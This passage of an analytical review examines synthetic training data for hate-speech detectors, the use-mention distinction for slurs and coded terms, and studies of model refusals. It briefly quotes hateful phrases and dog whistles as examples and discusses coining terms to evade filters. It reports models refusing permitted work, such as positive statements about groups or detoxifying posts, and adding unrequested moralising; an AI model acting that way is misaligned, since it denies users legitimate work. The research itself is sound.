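An earlier study, *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* (Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz, 2024), found little benefit for hate speech. They fine-tuned Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, on six collections of real posts and had it write over 40,000 toxic and 40,000 harmless texts for each. They then used a classifier trained on the real posts to discard texts that didn't seem to match their intended label. The table compares the best macro F1 that any detector reached with and without the remaining synthetic texts.

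| Collection | Toxic texts kept | Best F1, real data only | Best F1, with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4% | 92.6% | 89.6% |
| Founta | 13% | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| Stormfront | 57% | 83.6% | 81.3% |
| HatEval | 55% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| GermEval (German) | 13% | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Patronising language | 23% | 71.8% | 73.7% |

Synthetic data helped only with patronising language, such as condescending descriptions of poor or disabled people. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that GPT-3's harm filter kept the model from writing convincing hate but interfered less with condescension. This would explain why so few of the Davidson texts survived. It explains the Stormfront result less well, because more than half of those texts survived and detectors still did worse.

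Patronising language is arguably closer to implicit hate than the material in the other five collections, because it also depends on tone and assumption. But the gain of 1.9 points is small, and the researchers didn't test it for statistical significance. They also report mistakes in preparing the data, including some Spanish posts in the HatEval material and overlaps between training and test posts in two other collections. In GermEval, the overlap affected 75 of the 609 test posts.

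Large gains reported in other studies may partly reflect weak baselines. In earlier work, Tomer Wullach and colleagues reported that synthetic text from GPT-2 raised a detector's F1 on Founta from 68.8% to 75.4%. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz reached 81.9% on the same collection with no synthetic text. If the two teams calculated F1 in the same way, better training on the real posts could have improved the detector more than the synthetic text did.

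### Election tweets

Koshy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reported the largest gain for fine-tuned detectors with real training examples, in *Synthetic Data Generation Using LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Political Posts*. They labelled 6,499 tweets about the 2024 US presidential election as normal, offensive or hateful, and found 314 hateful ones. A further search raised the number to 430. GPT-3.5 then wrote 1,600 hateful tweets, based on real examples and on keywords for 15 election topics. The researchers removed near-duplicates and tweets that two annotators didn't accept as hateful, which left 807.

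Training on the synthetic tweets raised three detectors' F1 scores on the hateful class from 0.46 to 0.86, from 0.60 to 0.88 and from 0.67 to 0.88.

These figures would be remarkable if the test tweets were all real, but Koshy and colleagues don't say whether they were, only that they trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%. If they added the synthetic tweets before splitting the data, about 65% of the hateful tweets in the test would have been synthetic (807 of 1,237).

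A short calculation shows how much this could matter. The best detector originally found 67% of the hateful tweets. Suppose that the new training taught it to recognise every synthetic tweet but nothing more about real ones. Its recall on the mixed test would be:

0.652 × 1 + 0.348 × 0.67 ≈ 0.885

The paper reports a recall of 0.88. For the other two detectors, the same assumption predicts 0.88 and 0.80, and the paper reports 0.86 and 0.77. The match could be a coincidence and doesn't prove that the test contained synthetic tweets. But the scores are what one would expect if the detectors had learned to spot GPT-3.5's writing and had not improved on real tweets at all. Testing the same detectors on the real tweets alone would show whether they had improved.

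### Synthetic data in OpenAI's moderation model

At least one company has trained a working moderation tool partly on synthetic examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists "targeted synthetic data generation" among the sources of its training data, along with anonymised real data and expert labels.

The document gives one result, for an earlier version of the model. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised its AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the detector's average precision as its threshold falls and it catches more of the hateful texts. A perfect detector scores 1.

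OpenAI made these examples to correct a bias in the model, which had learned to associate the names of some groups with hate. The company took sentence templates that call their subject selfish or foolish and filled in either a group or an object. Filling in "Latino" made the sentence hateful, while "black blanket" made it harmless. The detector had to learn that neither the word "black" nor the insult was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. The gain is good evidence that synthetic data can fix a known fault in a detector, but it has little bearing on coded hate, because each hateful sentence names its target and insults it openly.

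### What the tests measure

A detector can do well on most of these collections without recognising any coded hate. Almohaimeed and colleagues counted the harmful posts in each general collection that contained no word from a list of about 1,800 offensive terms. These made up only 14% of the harmful posts in Davidson and 20.8% in HateXplain, two of the collections on which Zhang and colleagues tested PersonaHate. A detector that missed every such post in HateXplain could still reach 79% recall and, with few false alarms, an F1 well above the 71.3% that DeBERTa-v3 achieved there. Zhang and colleagues removed the offensive posts, so the shares in their tests may differ, but a gain of a few points on these collections could come entirely from open hate.

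The age of the test data is another problem. Davidson dates from 2017 and HateXplain from 2021, so any codes they contain have had years to appear in news articles and glossaries. A language model released since then may have learned those codes before being trained to detect hate, and may have seen the test posts themselves. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz raise this possibility for GPT-3 and four of their six collections. High scores on old codes are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would recognize a code that started circulating last month.

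Collections of implicit hate are a more relevant test, and the gains on them are modest. Training on ToxiGen improved the ranking of tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, but the ranking was still far from reliable, and Almohaimeed and colleagues got most of their improvement from correcting labels. Neither test measures performance on dog whistles or other code words separately. The other results don't fill this gap, because Karki and colleagues never trained RAKSHAK without its synthetic messages, and Koshy and colleagues asked for coded language in some of their synthetic tweets but give only one score for all hateful tweets together.

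A better test for documented codes could combine the dog whistles in Silent Signals with passages that use the same words innocently, but none of the studies above did this. A test for new codes would need posts more recent than all of the detector's training data.

### Asking a large model directly

A platform may not need a specially trained detector if it can give a large language model a description of hate speech and have it classify each post. On PersonaHate's four collections, this works slightly better than training a small model on synthetic text. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had the highest average F1, at 81.1%, and beat DeBERTa-v3 on all four collections. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 80.8% and GPT-4o-mini 79.7%.

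Newer or larger models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, scored 78.6%, slightly less than the older Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of any model on HateXplain, 87.5%, and one of the worst on Measuring Hate Speech, 48.0%. The collections define hate differently. A trained detector can learn the standard used in its training data, while a prompted model applies whatever standard it has already learned or been given.

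The main advantage of a small detector is speed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeBERTa-v3 processed 520 texts per second on a single graphics chip, 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, one chip could screen about 45 million posts a day, compared with fewer than half a million for Claude. A platform could use the small detector on everything and send only doubtful posts to a large model. This arrangement is weakest on coded posts, because a post that the small detector confidently scores as harmless never reaches the large model.

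#### How well large models know extremist vocabulary

Direct prompting also depends on whether the model knows the codes. de Kock and colleagues took about 3,050 words from each of two extremist forums, Incels and Stormfront, and asked seven openly available models from 2024 whether each word belonged to the forum's private vocabulary. The best model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront.

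The two tests weren't equally demanding, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Stormfront's vocabulary is much harder. The experts judged that 1,401 of the Incels words belonged to the private vocabulary, but only 399 of the Stormfront words. Answering "yes" to everything would have given an F1 of about 63% for Incels and 23% for Stormfront. Compared with those baselines, Llama 3.3 did better on Stormfront. Incels users also build many words from a few recurring parts, such as "maxx" in "looksmaxx", so a model that has learned the parts can often recognise an unfamiliar word.

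Full instructions in the prompt, including the forum's name and ideology, raised F1 by about ten points compared with a bare definition of in-group language. Adding example posts helped the models find more in-group terms but also made them misclassify more ordinary words, so F1 didn't consistently improve. Example posts did help a great deal when the models had to define words, so seeing a code word in use seems to make its meaning clearer without making it much easier to recognize as code.

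#### Training on real posts without labels

De Kock and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither synthetic sentences nor labels for the forum posts. They took XLM-T, a small language model built for social media text, and continued its general training on about nine million posts from each forum. In this training, the model guesses words that have been hidden from a post, and so learns which words the forum's users put together. They then trained it on a separate, labelled collection of radical content.

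The extra step of training on extremist forum posts raised macro F1 by 3.6 points on one task and 5.2 on another. It helped even when the posts came from a different ideology than the test material, and it also improved ordinary hate speech detection. These gains are comparable to the better results from synthetic data, and the model learns from sentences that extremists really wrote. It can learn a new code without anyone explaining it, as long as the code appears in enough of the posts. The method still needs labelled examples for the final step, and it requires access to forums whose users may move elsewhere or close them to outsiders.

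## Whether writing examples is use or mention

Some people may object to synthetic hate speech however much it helps detectors, because each hateful example is a new, complete piece of abuse. A defender can answer that it is wrong to use hateful language, but that a labelled example only mentions it, as a dictionary does when it lists a slur. This answer is more convincing for some examples than for others, and it relies on a distinction between use and mention that philosophers have found hard to define.

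### Using a word and talking about it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) introduces the distinction with two sentences, "Jim went to Paris" and "'Jim' has three letters". A speaker uses the name to talk about a man in the first sentence and mentions it to talk about a word in the second.

It is difficult to turn these examples into a definition. Quotation marks can't define mention, because speech has none and some writers use italics instead. Defining a mentioned word as one that refers to itself would make mentioning a word a way of using it. Paul Saka proposes that the difference between use and mention lies in what the speaker intends, and that quotation marks are only an optional way of showing it (quoted in Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever, *Notes to Quotation*, 2023).

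One traditional test for quotation is to swap in a synonym. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but "'Unmarried man' has eight letters" is false, because the first sentence is about the word, not bachelors. The test doesn't help much with dog whistles. Replacing "cosmopolitan" with "worldly" would ruin both a glossary entry on the term and an antisemite's message, because the covert meaning belongs to that particular word.

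Use and mention also overlap. In the encyclopedia's example, a writer reports that Quine said quotation "has a certain anomalous feature". The writer uses the quoted words to report Quine's opinion and mentions them as the words Quine chose.

In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, Sperber and Wilson (1981) treated irony as a kind of mention, which they called echoic mention. A person who says "lovely weather" in a downpour echoes a forecast or a hope, and lets the listener see that she rejects it. On this view, people can mention a thought as well as a word, without quotation marks or explicit comment.

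### Why a quoted slur can still offend

Mentioning a slur can offend people, even in a dictionary entry. The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that the offensiveness of quoted slurs counts against theories that locate the offence in a slur's meaning, which hold that a slur presents a whole group as contemptible. Quotation is supposed to suspend a word's usual meaning, so a quoted slur should be harmless if its meaning were the source of the offence. Anderson and Lepore concluded that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that the prohibition covers mentioning them too.

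*How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) argues that a slur's meaning remains available when a speaker quotes it, even though the speaker is directing attention to the word and away from the group. The article also distinguishes affective offence, an emotional reaction that any utterance of a slur can cause, from moral offence. A direct quotation can cause moral offence as well, because the person quoted used the slur to refer to the group.

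Lepore (2022), in *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations*, argues that a slur offends because its sound or spelling triggers associations. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that the sound offends because hearers recognise it as the sound of a particular word.

Much of this matters less for coded hate. Nobody prohibits the word "cosmopolitan", and its sound upsets hardly anyone, so a glossary can print it without offending readers as a slur would. Insinuation can still offend when quoted, because the offence lies in the thought. Someone who reads a quoted claim that a group is inferior still takes it in, even if the person quoting it plainly rejects it.

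### The case for mention

A training example pairs a sentence with a label. Together they make a statement about the sentence, "the following text is hateful", just as "'Jim' has three letters" makes a statement about a word. The researcher asserts only the label, would deny the sentence if asked, and doesn't address it to the people it demeans. If the label is wrong, the researcher has made a false statement about a piece of text but still hasn't expressed contempt for anyone.

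This view can explain why the sentence looks like a use of hateful language when read alone. The encyclopedia gives "Jim went to Paris" as an example of using a name, but its authors aren't claiming that anyone called Jim went anywhere. The name is used inside a sentence that they mention as a whole. In a synthetic example containing "cosmopolitan", the word likewise carries its antisemitic meaning inside a sentence that the researcher mentions as a whole.

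If Saka is right that intention decides whether a sentence is used or mentioned, the relevant intention is presumably the researcher's, since it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. In cases of theft or misuse, the defender can then say that someone who copies a sentence from the file and posts it on a forum is using it, although the researcher only mentioned it.

A label does little to show that a hateful sentence is being mentioned rather than used. A linguist who discusses a racist remark usually surrounds it with analysis that makes their attitude toward it clear. In a training file, the only sign of that attitude is a single word or digit attached to each of perhaps 100,000 sentences, most of which no human will ever read.

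### The case against

One objection to counting synthetic examples as mention is that they quote nothing, because they have no original speaker. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, whose view Hermans summarises, treat quotations as demonstrations of utterances that already exist. De Brabanter, in *On an Alleged Distinction Between Mixed Quotation and Scare Quoting*, discusses the sentence "Alice said that life 'is difficult to understand'", which seems false if Alice said nothing like it.

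But this requirement applies only to writers who attribute words to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can also quote newly invented words and symbols, and that readers understand such quotations without having seen the symbol before. It would be false to present ToxiGen's sentences as posts from a real forum, but a researcher can accurately quote them as text written by GPT-3.

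The objection that the model composes the content is harder to answer. Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary repeats expressions that people already used, whereas a generator asked for a new insinuation has to find something demeaning to suggest about a group and a plausible way to suggest it, as a hateful writer would. The defender can correctly reply that composing a statement isn't asserting it, but in doing so concedes that the researcher has created more hateful content, not just pointed at what already existed.

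Opponents can also argue that the sentence works as hate speech once someone removes the label. But so does a racist speech quoted in a newspaper once someone cuts away the rest of the article, so this alone doesn't show that writing the sentence is use rather than mention. Still, removing the labels from ToxiGen leaves a file of finished sentences, about half of which GPT-3 wrote in response to hateful seeds, while a glossary without its definitions is a list of mostly ordinary words.

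### Invented examples and lines of fiction

People have long written sentences that don't fit well as either quotation or hate speech, the two categories both sides use for synthetic examples. Linguists who invent sentences to show how a construction works, and novelists who write speeches for bigots, compose the words themselves without asserting them.

Fiction seems the closest parallel for PersonaHate, where each request describes a speaker and asks for that speaker's opinion. *The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006) discusses a theory of irony that suits this case. In that theory, an ironic speaker only pretends to perform a speech act, such as asserting or praising, and expects the audience to see through the pretence and recognise the critical attitude behind it.

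Readers of a novel know that it is fiction, and the rest of the text shows them what its author thinks of a character. A training set has no such audience. The detector doesn't recognise that the hate speech is invented, and researchers want sentences that readers can't tell from real posts. Hartvigsen and colleagues cited as a strength of ToxiGen that most annotators mistook its sentences for human writing.

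Sperber and Wilson's idea of echoing offers another way to classify the example as mention. A synthetic complaint about "cosmopolitans" could echo what antisemites generally think, even if no antisemite ever wrote that sentence. *Echo and Mention in the Dan Sperber and Deidre Wilson's Theory* objects that this notion is too broad, because it covers imagined utterances and implies that speakers echo themselves. This may be only a theoretical nuisance for irony, but it matters a good deal for synthetic hate speech. If an echo needs no original, every sentence a generator could write would count as mention, and the term would no longer distinguish mention from use.

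### Four requests

Explaining a documented dog whistle counts as mention on any of these views. When a model explains that "cosmopolitan" means "Jewish" to some antisemites, it writes only the explanation, and people have already used the word this way. Without the explanation, only an ordinary word remains. The model doesn't need fiction or invented examples to explain the term.

The comparison with a linguist's example works best when the request is to put "cosmopolitan" into a new sentence. Dictionaries print invented sentences to show how people use a word, and a sentence showing the covert use does the same. The opponent's arguments have some force here, since the result is a complete post that someone could copy. But the code and the prejudice were already in circulation, so the model has contributed little. The comparison weakens as the number of sentences grows, because two or three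 are enough to show a human reader what the word means. A detector might need 10,000, which is a reason to write them, but that reason rests on their usefulness for training rather than on their value as illustrations.

The case for mention is weaker when the request is for a new insinuation about a group. There is no code word to display, and almost everything that matters in the sentence is the demeaning thought. It still formally counts as mention, because nobody asserts the thought. But the glossary entry was innocent because its writer was describing language other people use, and the writer of a new insinuation is not doing that. The fiction comparison holds up better, since novelists do write new insinuations for their characters. Much depends on how new the insinuation is. Restating a centuries-old stereotype is close to echoing it, but if the model invents an accusation that nobody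 has made before, the opponent is right that it has created a prejudice.

All three views fit badly when someone asks a model to coin a euphemism that detectors will miss. A coinage is a mention in form, since the coiner writes "let this word stand for that group". But that statement creates the word's meaning rather than describing how anyone speaks, and the word is hardly a specimen of coded hate if no community uses it. The comparison to fiction also fits badly, because a novelist may invent slurs for an imaginary country but has no reason to check them against real moderation software.

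Choosing the word for its effect on detectors adds a further problem. The coined word would help a hateful writer get past a filter whether the person who first wrote it down was using it or mentioning it. Similarly, someone who prints a password inside quotation marks has only mentioned it, but has still given it away. ALICE's sentences share this problem because the program picked their words to mislead a classifier.

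### What a mention leaves open

The password example shows that a mention can be harmful. The argument also fails in the other direction, because some rules punish mentions that seem entirely innocent. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* describes a Wisconsin school district that had a zero-tolerance policy on racial slurs and fired a Black security guard for repeating a slur while telling a student not to call him by it. He was objecting to the word, and a policy based on what the speaker was doing with it would have spared him.

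Some people think that speakers should avoid the worst slurs even in quotation. Language Log's *Unmasking Slurs* connects this position with a widespread belief that merely pronouncing such a word does damage, including in news reports and scholarship. Anderson and Lepore call the position silentism. People who hold it can accept that a scholar who quotes a slur only mentions it, and still think that courtesy to its targets is a reason to write it differently.

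*No Harm Still Foul* argues that slurring is wrong independently of its effects on an audience, whereas most earlier theories explained the wrong by effects such as offence or incitement. If that is right, a training set can't be defended solely on the ground that nobody outside the laboratory reads it. The researcher would also have to show that nobody involved in making it was slurring anyone. The argument from mention helps to show this, since the researcher expresses no contempt for the group.

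Calling a synthetic example a mention answers the accusation that the researcher is attacking somebody, but it leaves open whether the example is needed, who might misuse it and whether something milder would do. Developers can't settle those questions by letting a model mention hate speech but not use it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that people disagree about mentioning certain slurs, especially when a version without the slur is easily available. By the same reasoning, researchers who can get real coded uses of "cosmopolitan" from a collection such as Silent Signals have less reason to generate new ones.

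### Detectors that confuse the two

Gligorić and colleagues focused mainly on a practical form of the use-mention distinction. People who answer hate speech often have to repeat some of it. One reply in their data begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". A detector that reacts to the repeated phrase will flag the reply along with the post it answers.

To measure how often this happens, Gligorić and colleagues collected 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and responses to them. Some pairs concerned hate speech, with responses written by human experts, and others concerned misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines. The longest passage shared by a statement and its response averaged 3.44 words. Two annotators checked 160 of the statements and confirmed that the original posts used the harmful phrases and the responses mentioned them.

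Three OpenAI models first classified each text as using or mentioning the harmful language. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it still misclassified 20% of the responses to hate speech as use. It misclassified only 4.4% of the hateful statements as mention. These models and several existing detectors then classified whether each text was hate speech. The table shows six of the results.

| Detector | Responses flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
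|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective API, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective API, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa hate speech detector | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test used about 90 texts of each kind and that GPT-4 wrongly flagged eight responses. With so few texts, the margins of error are wide, from about 4 to 10 percentage points.

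Confusing mention with use seems to account for some of the wrong flags. For hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the responses it had misclassified as use and 4.5% of those it had correctly classified as mention. This is a correlation, and difficult texts might cause both errors, but the gap is large and two older models showed a similar one.

Group names made a difference too. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the responses defending Jewish people, compared with 1.2% for women and 0.8% for migrants. Quotation marks didn't prevent flagging. Among responses to hate speech, GPT-4 flagged two of the seven with quotation marks (28.6%) and six of the 83 without them (7.2%), which is weak evidence that quotation marks make flagging more likely.

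#### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then changed GPT-4's instructions to define use and mention, explain that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and include worked examples. The new instructions also told the model to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the language and then whether the text was hateful.

The share of responses wrongly flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while GPT-4 still caught 77.6% of hateful statements, down from 80.0%. The worked examples alone reduced the wrong flags to 5.0%, and the explanation alone to 5.4%. For misinformation, the full version reduced them from 10.2% to 4.2%. The reported reductions for hate speech are consistent with a drop from 23 wrong flags to 4, so the improvement is substantial but based on few texts.

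GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors may make fewer of these mistakes without special instructions. But when Tonneau and colleagues tested newer detectors on real tweets in 2026, the false alarms still included tweets that quoted hate without expressing it.

### Condemned hate among the harmless examples

HateBERT, trained on the synthetic data in ToxiGen, had the worst result in the table. It flagged only 22.2% of the hateful statements, but 24.4% of the responses condemning them. GPT-4 with its original instructions flagged about 80% of the hateful statements and 9% of the responses.

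ToxiGen's harmless half probably contributes to this. It is mostly neutral or friendly sentences about groups, which Hartvigsen and colleagues included so that a group's name would not predict the label. These sentences contain few hateful phrases, and a detector can't learn that a phrase may appear in harmless text if its training data includes that phrase only under the label "hateful". This explanation is untested, because Gligorić and colleagues didn't retrain HateBERT with condemnations added. Their own improvement came from instructions, not training.

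The remedy would extend ToxiGen's method from names to phrases. The training set could pair every hateful sentence with a text labeled "harmless" that repeats the sentence's key words to reject them. Gligorić and colleagues' pairs already have this form.

For a coded term such as "cosmopolitan", the training set should include not only ordinary and antisemitic uses but also texts that explain or criticise the antisemitic sense. Without such texts, a detector would probably flag the journalists and researchers who expose the code, since they put the word next to talk of Jews and conspiracies. Even GPT-4 marked some passages as coded uses when it sorted them for Silent Signals, although the speaker had only referred to the covert meaning.

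Common ways of making synthetic data remove texts that describe or discuss hate speech, or give them the wrong label. Some of Casula and colleagues' paraphrases merely described a hateful post but kept its label, so detectors trained on the unfiltered data learned to treat descriptions of hate as hateful. Zhang and colleagues counted texts that discussed hate speech in the abstract as refusals and filtered them out. Some of the discarded texts might have made good harmless examples, but any that merely attached a disclaimer to a hateful statement would not, so a person would have to sort them.

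#### Angry replies and false quotation

Experts tend to write calm, well-informed condemnations, but many real ones are neither. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied replies in 104 hateful Reddit communities. Using Perspective API, they found that replies opposing hate were on average 88% more toxic than other non-hateful comments in the same communities. Some of that difference may come from the scoring tool, which reacts to hateful phrases that a reply repeats. Even so, a detector trained only on polite rebuttals would probably keep flagging rude ones. Language models may not be the best source of rude rebuttals either, since Hickey and colleagues cite work showing that machine-written counterspeech still differs from what people write.

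Labelling such replies takes care. Three annotators sorted 336 pairs of comments from these communities into hate, opposition to hate, and everything else. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. With that much disagreement, a training set would contain a fair number of wrong labels unless several people judged each text.

A detector could also overgeneralize and treat any hateful phrase as harmless if it appears in quotation marks or after words such as "some people claim". Gligorić and colleagues warn that speakers can use a mention to hide what they mean, and that their own instructions might let through hate written as counterspeech. The training set therefore also needs examples labelled "hateful" in which the writer quotes a hateful phrase and agrees with it.

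## How models have answered these requests

For PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues sent three commercial models 3,400 direct requests each for hateful text, covering 34 groups. GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of the requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused every one. All three models refused less often when the request was framed differently.

A model that answers none of 3,400 independent requests probably has a true answer rate below 0.1%, but these requests may not have been independent. If the researchers used one fixed wording, they had only 34 different requests and sent each about 100 times. The result would then show that the models reliably refuse one particular sentence, but not how they would answer someone who described a research project and asked for a few examples.

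### Usable answers from eight models

Refusals varied widely among the eight generators in the full run for the dataset. The table shows the share of requests that produced a usable answer and the share of those answers that the judges labelled hateful. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Generator | Usable answers | Labelled hateful | Hateful texts (approx.) | Requests per hateful text |
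|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 800 | 189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1,200 | 128 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 3,900 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 67.1% | 17.5% | 18,200 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 71.4% | 15.2% | 16,900 | 9 |
| Mistral | 78.9% | 15.1% | 18,500 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 | 89.7% | 15.3% | 21,300 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 99.2% | 18.7% | 28,800 | 5 |

The three commercial models, at the top of the table, wrote about 6,000 of the 109,788 hateful texts (5.5%), although they wrote a fifth of all usable texts. Five small models that anyone can download wrote almost all of the hateful half of PersonaHate.

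These totals depend on the hate rates in the third column, which gives 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper gives much higher rates for that model elsewhere, but 3.6% is probably right. Multiplying each model's rate in the table by its number of texts and adding the results gives a total within 30 of the reported 109,788, which would be very unlikely if the GPT-4o-mini rate were badly wrong.

A model can refuse few requests and still write little hate. GPT-4o-mini gave slightly more usable answers than Qwen 2.5 but produced less than a quarter as many hateful texts. It seems to have answered many requests with something mild, which would count as compliance if only refusals were measured. Comparing models by refusal rate alone would hide this difference, which matters both to researchers who need hateful examples and to developers who want to prevent them.

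Half of the requests asked for a positive view of a group. Claude failed to give a usable answer to 87.7% of all requests. Even if it refused every request for a negative view, those would account for only 50 of the 87.7 percentage points. The other 37.7 points must come from requests for a positive view, so Claude failed to give a usable answer to at least 75% of those. The same reasoning gives at least 60% for Gemini. Both models therefore often refused to write something favourable about a group. The requested opinion can't have triggered these refusals, so the models were probably reacting to the group's name, the speaker's profile or some other part of the request.

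The share of usable answers across all eight models also varied with the group targeted. Each group appeared in 36,560 requests, and the models gave usable answers to 56% of those about Jews, 57% about Black people, 68% about women and 71% about men. Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences entirely to refusals. Balanced sampling removed the imbalance from PersonaHate's training set, but a smaller project could end up with the fewest examples for the groups that people attack most.

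All of these generators date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have released newer models since, so current models may refuse more or less often. Zhang and colleagues tested one newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a different task, classifying posts as hateful or not, and it failed to give a valid answer 0.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had refused every direct request to write hate, failed to give a valid classification 0.025% of the time. Models evidently don't refuse to classify hateful text as they refuse to write it.

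### Disguised refusals

Some answers were indirect refusals, such as general remarks about hate speech or comments that began "As a language model". Zhang and colleagues looked for such answers in their second check and flagged between 0.1% (Gemini) and 14.0% (Claude) of each model's output.

Gemini and Claude had similar rates of usable answers, so these figures suggest that they declined differently. Gemini nearly always declined openly, while Claude sometimes wrote an essay about prejudice. If Claude's 12.3% still includes these essays, and the 14.0% is their share of the answers that passed the first check, its true rate of usable answers was about 10.6%.

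Open refusals cause researchers little trouble because a program can delete them. Disguised refusals are worse because they can end up in the training data labeled "hateful".

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models against the behaviour rules that developers publish and found the same difference in style. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, refusals were supposed to be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT-4.1 mostly managed this, but Claude models scored poorly because many of their refusals were long and included commentary that a reader could take as judgemental. Longer refusals may well be kinder or more informative in a conversation, but they are harder to filter out of a dataset.

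### Refusing to remove the hate

Some models refuse even to make hateful text harmless. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to "detoxify" real posts, which means rewriting them politely while keeping their meaning. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, all from 2025 or earlier. The posts came from three English collections totaling about 47,000 toxic texts. The instruction was one plain sentence, and a correct answer would contain no hate.

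Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection. On tweets from the Davidson collection, they ran from 2.7% for Qwen3 to 16.9% for Mistral, and on ParaDetox, a collection made for this kind of rewriting, from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for Gemma 3. Several models refused most often on HateXplain, where GPT-3.5 refused 19.4% of the posts, Mistral 26.4% and Mixtral 32.5%. Mixtral had the lowest rate on one collection and the highest on another, so how readily a model refuses can't be summarized in a single rate.

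These rates include partial refusals, in which the model rewrote the text but added unrequested moral advice. Another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, identified the refusals. Im and colleagues checked it on 200 outputs, half of which it had flagged. Two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of them, but Phi-4 agreed with one of those people on only 83.5%, disagreeing on 33 outputs. At worst, Phi-4 wrongly flagged all 33, and a third of the reported refusals would be false alarms. Even then, some models would have refused to clean up one hateful post in five.

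#### The effect of group names

Im and colleagues then looked at which posts the models refused. For each subject, such as religion or nationality, they calculated a ratio:

R = share of the subject among refused posts / share of the subject in the whole collection

A ratio of 1 means that the models refused posts on a subject as often as posts in general. Averaged across models and collections, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. Race and ethnicity, sexual orientation, culture and social class fell between 1.16 and 1.30, and gender had the lowest ratio, 0.81. If one in ten posts concerned nationality, about one in six refused posts would concern it. The models were roughly twice as likely to refuse a post about nationality as one about gender.

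An automatic classifier scored the refused posts as more toxic on average than the rest, which could explain part of the pattern if posts about nationality and religion were more toxic. But toxicity doesn't explain why several models did worst on HateXplain, since the posts they refused there had lower toxicity scores than those they refused in the other two collections. Im and colleagues suggest that HateXplain caused more refusals because it names groups more often. Swearing was probably not the main trigger there, since only about a fifth of the refused posts contained any.

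The models appear to react to the names of groups, a weakness they share with older hate speech detectors. Coded hate speech should therefore cause fewer refusals than open hate, because a sentence about "cosmopolitans" doesn't name a group. This prediction follows from the results but is untested, because Im and colleagues didn't separate coded posts from open ones. If it holds, refusals would protect least against the kind of hate that detectors also miss.

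Refusals also differed by language. In a further test, Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts. These came from a different source than the English posts, so language may not be the only reason for the difference.

### OpenAI's rules for hateful text

Some of these refusals follow from the developers' own rules, while others break them. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025, discussed here, gives every rule a level of authority. Users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change many defaults, such as the tone of an answer. But neither they nor OpenAI's own messages to the model during use can override a rule at the highest level, called "root". The rules on hateful and extremist content are both root rules.

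OpenAI forbids its models to generate hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises. They may refer to or depict such content "from an objective point of view" in a critical, analytical or educational context, as long as they don't endorse it. They also must not praise, endorse or aid an extremist agenda that promotes violence, but they may discuss one factually or critically.

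Two examples show how OpenAI applies the extremism rule. In the first, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and wants to know why it is harmful. The recommended answer quotes one line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet, identifies it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises its target. OpenAI considers it a violation to give the same line with only a date and a remark that the slogan was common. In the second example, a user asks for a recruitment pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS. The model should decline and offer a general account of how such pamphlets work. OpenAI considers writing the pamphlet a violation even if the model first disowns its views.

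The recommended reply to the pamphlet request is good advice for a conversation, but in a data pipeline it could easily become a disguised refusal, because it contains several sentences about extremist propaganda that a poorly designed filter might keep.

#### Text that the user supplies

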